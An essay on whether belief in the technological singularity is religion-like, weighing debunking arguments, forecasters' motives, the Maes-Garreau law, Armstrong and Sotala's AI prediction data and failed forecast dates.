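Suppose a dowser and a geologist both tell a farmer that there is water under his field. The dowser felt a stick twitch, and the geologist studied the rock and the neighbours' wells. The farmer drills and finds water, so both were right. But the dowser's reason was still bad, and the geologist's would have been good even if the well had been dry.

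When we can't examine someone's reasons, their success can be evidence that the reasons were good. In a hypothetical case, half of all water-finders use a method that works eight times in ten, and the other half guess and succeed one time in ten. If a farmer knows only that a stranger found water, the chance that the stranger used the method is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 89 percent. If the farmer watched the stranger guess, the success should not change his mind. The believers of 2012 published their arguments, so we too can judge their reasons directly, and later success should not change that judgment.

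Some of their arguments have fared better than others. In 2002 Kurzweil bet that by 2029 a machine would pass a Turing test with interviews lasting hours, a far stricter test than Jones and Bergen's. He may well win, but his date has held up better than his reasoning. He expected such a machine to come from modelling the brain region by region, whereas the machines that hold conversations today came from training neural networks on huge amounts of text. Chalmers doubted that people would write human-level AI directly as a program and thought learning was a more promising route, which was a good guess. But he also said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, which now looks too cautious.

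The same rule applies to the critics. It was reasonable in 2012 to be struck by how badly computers talked, and the chatbots of 2025 do not change that. The critics' mistake was to treat the machines of one year as a good guide to the next hundred years. This inference was weak even in 2012, as they partly conceded.

### Believing it today

Given the new results, nobody in 2026 could repeat the paper's claim that nothing we perceive gives us reason to expect human-level AI. Its estimate that people were unlikely to build such machines relied on a long record of failure at language and programming, which has since ended.

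Their most technical doubt was that human minds might have some power beyond that of any ordinary computer. This is still logically possible, and no Turing test can rule it out. But one would most expect such a power to show in mathematics, where ordinary computers are now proving theorems that defeated mathematicians for generations. Anyone who takes the possibility seriously has to explain why the extra power did not help those mathematicians more.

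Someone who expects machines to surpass people in most intellectual work therefore has far better evidence than anyone had in 2012, much of it from direct observation. None of it concerns whether a person could survive as software, so believers in uploading have about as much support as they had when Proudfoot wrote. Nor does the evidence yet justify certainty that a runaway explosion has begun. If AI does more and more of the research but DeepMind's index keeps rising at the same rate, Good's loop is weaker than he thought. If the index starts rising much faster without a matching increase in chips or staff, that will be evidence against the sceptics about the third premise.

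## Whether likeness to religion counts against a belief

Critics who call the singularity a religion usually want people to doubt it. The label alone gives no reason to, since many beliefs resemble religion in some way and some of them are true. But a respectable argument does start from the resemblance:

1. For at least two thousand years, people have announced that the world would soon change completely and that believers would escape death. When they gave dates, the dates passed and it didn't happen.
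2. They believed these things because the predictions were comforting or exciting, not because they had good evidence.
3. The singularity offers much the same comfort and excitement.
4. So people would probably believe in the singularity even if it were not coming, and their belief is little reason to expect it.

In this argument, the likeness to religion is a sign of a possible cause of the belief. The argument does not assume that religion is false, so a devout Christian who has seen many predicted dates for the Second Coming pass could accept it. It also does not rule out the singularity. Geraci's parallels, where they hold, support only the third step.

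### The priest and the primeval atom

Defenders usually reply that the critics commit the genetic fallacy, judging a claim false merely because of its origin. The history of cosmology shows why this is a mistake. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". This sounded like Genesis, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who preferred a universe without a beginning, thought that was part of its appeal. In 1965 two radio astronomers in New Jersey reported faint radiation coming from every direction in the sky. A hot, dense early universe would have left such radiation behind, and Hoyle's theory had trouble explaining it, so the discovery supported the idea of a beginning regardless of Lemaître's religion.

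Sigmund Freud thought religion grew out of wishes, but he avoided the fallacy of treating that origin as proof that it was false. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), he defined an illusion as a belief held largely because of a wish, and added that illusions need not be false. He wrote that a middle-class girl may believe that a prince will come and marry her, and that a few such marriages have happened.

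The reply about the genetic fallacy correctly answers anyone who says that the singularity is false because it resembles the rapture. It does not answer the four-step argument, which is about whether believers have good reasons. Philosophers call this kind of argument a debunking argument. It tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Similarly, a stopped clock is right twice a day, but nobody should rely on it even then, because it would show the same time at any other hour.

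A critic who wants to debunk belief in the singularity has to show that hope or fear produced the belief and would have done so even if the evidence had pointed the other way. Terror management theory was an attempt to explain what caused the belief, but its main experiments have replicated poorly.

### Two hopeful forecasters

Ines and Paul each have a brother with the same rare illness, and a company is testing a drug for it. Both badly want regulators to approve the drug, and both predict that they will. Paul has read nothing about the drug, but Ines has read the trial results, in which 40 of 50 patients who took it improved, compared with 15 of 50 who took a placebo.

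If the trial had gone badly, Ines would have changed her mind, though perhaps later than she should have. Paul would have made the same prediction. Suppose that regulators approve one in ten drugs of this kind, and that Paul would predict approval for all of them. Hearing his prediction then tells us nothing, and the chance of approval stays at 10 percent. Suppose that Ines would predict approval for 95 percent of the drugs that succeed and, because she is hopeful, for 30 percent of those that fail. Her prediction raises the chance to

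(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.26

or 26 percent. If a reader with no sick brother made the mistake for only 10 percent of the failures, the same prediction would raise it to 51 percent.

Ines's hope is a reason to trust her word less, but not to dismiss it. Her hope matters much less once she shows us the trial results, because we can then judge them ourselves. She may have overlooked another trial that went badly, but we can find out by looking for other trials.

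The same is true of the singularity. Someone who expects it only because Kurzweil does has good reason to care about Kurzweil's motives, but someone who has worked through Chalmers's premises has much less reason to care about Chalmers's motives. Yudkowsky accepts the standard that debunkers apply. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told Horgan that nobody can reach a well-calibrated belief that something is 99 percent probable without good starting assumptions and strong evidence. He considered this a law like those of thermodynamics, not merely good advice.

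According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil traces his interest in future technology to the loss of his father, and he is certain that his father will be back soon. But nobody knows how to collect the memories in a living brain, let alone a dead one. The same piece credits him with predicting in 1990 that a computer would win at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997, and in 1999 that military drones would be common by 2009. He had data for the chess prediction, since programs had been climbing the rating lists for years, but he has almost none for his father's return. His motives may well have been the same in both cases, so we cannot use them to judge which of his forecasts to trust.

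### Do forecasters schedule their own rescue?

If fear of death drives forecasts of the singularity, it should affect the dates people predict. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly traced this idea to a talk that Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave in 1993. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, Maes looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would download their minds into computers. She then compared the dates they gave with the years they would turn seventy, and the dates matched for each of them. She did not write up the talk or keep the data.

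In 2007 Kelly made a new list of predictions of the singularity and proposed a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's own lifetime. Half of the people on his list expected the singularity before they died, assuming that they would live to 100. This is weak support for the law, because the other half did not, even with that generous assumption, and anyone under sixty who predicts something within forty years will fit it. Maes's result was more striking because the dates fell near the end of each person's life. Kelly also gave an innocent explanation, that people find it hard to picture the world after their own death and so place whatever they can imagine before it.

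Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala ran a better test in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Two researchers for the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the middle of a range or the year given even odds. For the 55 predictions where they could estimate how long the predictor would live, he and Sotala measured the gap between the predicted arrival of AI and the predictor's expected death.

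In a section headed "Nerds Don't Get Raptured", Armstrong and Sotala reported that only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. In an earlier version of the test, described in *AI timeline predictions*, 6 of 37 did. They did not say how many would do so by chance. But if the gaps between predicted date and expected death were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about 17 percent would fall within that ten-year window, which is not much less than they found.

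Another test uses the predictors' ages. If everyone expected AI in the year of their own death, a thirty-year-old would put it about fifty years away and a seventy-year-old about fifteen. In an edited version of the same data, AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and predicted time to AI. A perfect match would be −1, and zero would mean no relationship.

Both tests concern human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone's life. AI Impacts points out that the law may still hold for uploading, the subject Maes had studied. So the charge of wishful dating fails for human-level AI, the subject of Chalmers's first premise, but nobody has refuted it for the hope that Proudfoot criticised.

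The Singularity Institute had paid for the database and Sotala worked there, which might raise suspicion, but Armstrong and Sotala published their data, and their other findings reflected poorly on the forecasters. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years away. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala reported a common explanation that a forecaster who says "twenty years" gets credit for working on something important and is unlikely to be proved wrong before retiring.

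AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* likewise found that people writing before and after 2000 predicted AI a similar number of years away, although six predictions from before 1980 were unusually early. Repeating the same estimate over time can be reasonable, because if something has the same small chance of happening every year, the expected wait never gets shorter. But a forecaster who extends a hardware trend to a fixed target should find the target a year closer each year.

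Another of the study's findings was wrong. Armstrong and Sotala had reported that experts and non-experts made very similar predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had mistaken a spreadsheet column on how people arrived at their predictions for one on whether they were experts. As a result, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The mistake did not affect the test of life expectancy, which did not use that column.

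Armstrong then divided the predictions properly by group. Among researchers who specialised in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. This pattern would fit people believing what suited them, since AGI researchers had staked their careers on the idea. But people who already think AGI is near are also more likely to work on it and, as a reader of the original post noted, to talk about it in public.

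AI Impacts suggested checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Someone who expects AI to arrive in ten years and kill her is not comforting herself, although she may like the thought of living at the most important moment in history.

### When the date passes

William Miller, a farmer in New York State, persuaded thousands of Americans that Christ would return by 1844, and his followers finally settled on 22 October. When the day passed, many gave up. Others calculated new dates. Some decided that the date had been right but that the event had taken place in heaven, so nothing anyone could observe would count against their belief.

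Believers in the singularity have had fewer chances to react this way. In a chapter of the volume edited by Eden and colleagues, Bringsjord and his co-authors listed four predicted dates: Good's 2000, Vinge's 2005 to 2030, Yudkowsky's 2021 and Kurzweil's 2030. Only Good's and Yudkowsky's dates have passed.

Good's 1965 article began with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998 he still forecast such a machine, but wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He did not claim that the machine had secretly arrived by 2000.

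Yudkowsky was a teenager when he proposed 2021 as the date of the singularity, and he gave it up long before it came. He has also told readers to treat anything he wrote before 2002 as the work of another person with the same name. Neither was an excuse for a failed prediction, because he did both before the date arrived.

Still, both men went on believing that superintelligence was coming, and a critic may fairly say that "some day" is hard to refute. Whether this counts against the belief depends on what it was based on. American geologists predicted that a moderate earthquake would strike Parkfield, California, by 1993, but it did not come until 2004. In the meantime they had no reason to stop believing in the fault, because their evidence for it did not depend on their method of dating the earthquake. Chalmers's case is similar, since he did not derive his premises from a date. Kurzweil,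 however, used the same curves to argue that the singularity would come and to work out when, so a failed date would count against both claims.

The period in which Vinge predicted the singularity has not ended. He said only that he would be surprised if it came after 2030, and in 2007 he gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen". Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* nonetheless gave 2030 as his absolute deadline and complained of the singularity's "near-term certainty".

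Kurzweil has kept his main dates for decades, and 2029 will test them. He has been more lenient with his smaller forecasts. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and found 86 percent correct or essentially correct. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, included his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* among five famous cases. When Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the book's forecasts for 2009, they judged fewer than half to be true. Some of the forecasts were vague enough to allow honest disagreement, but a gap that large suggests that Kurzweil was reinterpreting what he had written, which is the closest parallel here to what Miller's followers did.

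### Which record counts?

The four-step argument relies on a base rate, or how often predictions of a certain kind come true. Suppose 200 groups have named a date for the end of the world and all were wrong. By Laplace's rule, the next group has a 1 in 202 chance of being right, or about half a percent. But a critic first has to show that the singularity belongs with those predictions.

Readers of *AI timeline predictions* argued in the comments about which class of predictions AI belonged to. One looked for other events that people had kept expecting within fifty years or so, and the only obvious examples he could find were the rapture and similar scares. Another suspected him of choosing the class that gave the answer he wanted, and asked why AI did not belong with progress in space travel, energy or neuroscience. Others suggested technologies that promised great abundance. Of these, mass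 production, electricity, scientific farming, and recorded sound and film had arrived, while nuclear fusion, space colonies and molecular nanotechnology had not. With four successes in seven, Laplace's rule gives the next such technology a 56 percent chance. The list is unreliable because people made it from memory in a comment thread, but changing the class alone raised the estimate from half a percent to more than 50 percent.

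The record of past predictions is especially unhelpful about extinction. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so every such prediction on record has to be a failure.

The failure rate of past forecasts applies to a new forecast only if people arrived at it in a similar way. Miller calculated his date from the Book of Daniel, so its failure is a good reason to distrust other dates calculated from that book, but Vinge got his mostly from computer hardware. It is more natural to compare a dated forecast of AI with earlier ones, and all 15 that had expired by 2012 were wrong. That record is a serious reason to distrust the dates, and critics can cite it without mentioning religion. It is a weaker reason to think that AI would never come, because any forecast that expires before an invention is built is wrong, even if the invention is built later.

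Another reader of the post compared the singularity with Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000 because they stored years as two digits. He called both of them computer-based eschatologies and thought they would spread in similar ways whether or not they were true. Y2K did have a date, a looming catastrophe and people stockpiling food, but it also had a real cause, which programmers could find by reading the code. People still disagree about how much would have gone wrong if programmers hadn't spent years repairing it, and Y2K's resemblance to an apocalypse doesn't help settle that question.

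### Rival churches

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi described believers and disbelievers in "true AI" as members of two churches. He gave the Singularitarians three dogmas: that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it may well dominate humanity, and that people alive today must prevent it or make it safe. He saw in these dogmas a battle between good and evil, a call to act before it is too late, and a promise of salvation. None of the dogmas involves uploading or living forever, so his Singularitarian resembles Bostrom more than Kurzweil.

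Floridi used the name "AItheists" for people who believe that computers only shuffle symbols and therefore can never think, and he counted the philosopher John Searle among them. He thought they were overreacting to the other church, the Singularitarians, out of irritation, and that they kept changing what a computer would have to do to prove them wrong.

Floridi presented his view as the middle ground, but he called true AI "utterly implausible" and worry about superintelligence "laughable", which puts him with the AItheists on whether to expect such machines. His reasons had little to do with religion. He wrote that nobody knew how to build true AI or understood the brain well, and that growth that looks exponential often levels off. He quoted a joke from The Economist, which noted that the average turkey had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to over 30 and calculated that turkeys would be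 as big as people in 150 years. The joke is a fair objection to Kurzweil's curves but not to Good's loop of machines designing better machines, which doesn't depend on extending a curve.

Floridi also called Singularitarianism irrefutable, "like all views based on faith". That is hard to reconcile with Good's predicted date, which had proved wrong, or with Vinge's remark that hardware progress might level off and the machines might not awaken. Floridi complained that Singularitarians like dates far enough away that they will not be around to be proved wrong, while people who cite the Maes–Garreau law accuse them of choosing dates early enough to be saved. A critic who can attribute a near date to fear of death and a distant one to fear of embarrassment can explain any date, so the explanation is no reason to distrust a particular one.

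Floridi backed his opinion with a promise to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test competition, before 16 July 2018. No program won it. He wished Singularitarians were as bold, but Kurzweil had been betting on the Turing test since 2002.

*Future of AI 5* (2016) stated the motive more directly. It said that people without religion have to come to terms with the finality of death, and voiced a growing suspicion that some of them had not. Defenders alleged a motive too. Anissimov, for example, suspected that his opponents started from a need for humans to be special. If wishing to live forever or to be special discredits a position, both sides are discredited, and neither accusation is evidence about machines.

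Some sympathisers accepted the religious label. In 2011, *technological singularity as religious* accepted a dictionary definition of religion that included faith in pursuits of supreme importance. It also agreed that many people had something like blind faith that the singularity would turn out well. Under so broad a definition, calling a belief religious is no criticism, but calling it blind faith is a criticism whether or not the belief counts as religious.

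In *Godseed* (2014), the computer scientist Eray Özkural called people who feared superintelligence "AI eschatologists", although he hoped for "practical technological immortality" through brain simulation. Geraci had applied the language of apocalypse to that same hope.

Özkural's main argument did not depend on calling the belief religious. He said that the warnings require a long series of unlikely steps. For instance, the AI has to be an agent that pursues its own goals, not a program that only answers questions. It also has to improve itself very quickly, although experiments and manufacturing would slow it down. This is the right kind of objection, but he included too many steps. One of them, that a dictatorship run by a United Nations AI is plausible, concerns a remedy he attributed to his opponents, and a bad remedy does not make the danger less likely.

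Kelly also made an objection that did not depend on the forecasters' motives, such as fear of death. In *Thinkism*, he argued that nobody need worry about a singularity in their lifetime, because the idea assumes that a smarter AI could rapidly solve every remaining technical problem, and more intelligence alone would not do that.

### Dropping the word

By 2014 some of the people who took superintelligence most seriously had stopped using the word "singularity". The Singularity Institute dropped it from its name in 2013. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that people used the word in too many senses and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura", meaning it suggested the coming of a perfect age. He preferred the term "intelligence explosion".

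Bostrom changed more than the label. Kurzweil had promised a date and a happy outcome, and Bostrom promised neither in his book. But he kept Good's loop, so anyone who objects to the loop has the same reason to object under the new name.

Amnon Eden, one of the editors of the 2012 collection, kept the word "singularity" and tried to defend it. In *The Singularity Controversy*, written for policymakers, Eden (2016) complained that critics were dismissing the whole debate as cultish nonsense. He found that careful accounts of the singularity all involve superintelligence, acceleration and a sharp break in human history. He also separated two scenarios that newspapers often confused: one in which machines surpass us and may destroy us, and another in which people merge with technology and overcome disease and ageing. This distinction helps in judging the charge of religion, because most of Geraci's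 parallels belong to the second scenario.

Eden then distinguished scientific hypotheses from what he called "pulp" singularities, such as the robot uprising in the *Terminator* films. Serious authors, he wrote, worry about indifferent machines rather than hostile ones. This is a good answer to critics who attack the plots of films, but it doesn't address Proudfoot or Bringsjord, who had quoted published arguments. Eden mentioned their charge that the belief was religious in a passage on implausible or incoherent singularities, but did not reply to it.

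He was also too generous in calling the remaining versions scientific. He admitted that nobody had a practical way to measure whether machines were becoming more intelligent, which makes a hypothesis about superintelligence hard to test. He also wrote that experts largely agreed about when human-level AI would arrive, but Armstrong and Sotala had found that predictions fifty years apart were common.

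Eden's three-part definition makes it easier to disagree about specific claims. His example was the physicist Eric Chaisson, who measures the complexity of galaxies, animals and machines by how much energy flows through each gram every second. Chaisson accepted that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may come, but he denied that it would be a greater break than earlier steps in cosmic history. Others can dispute Chaisson's measure or his reading of that history without first deciding whether anyone's belief is a religion.
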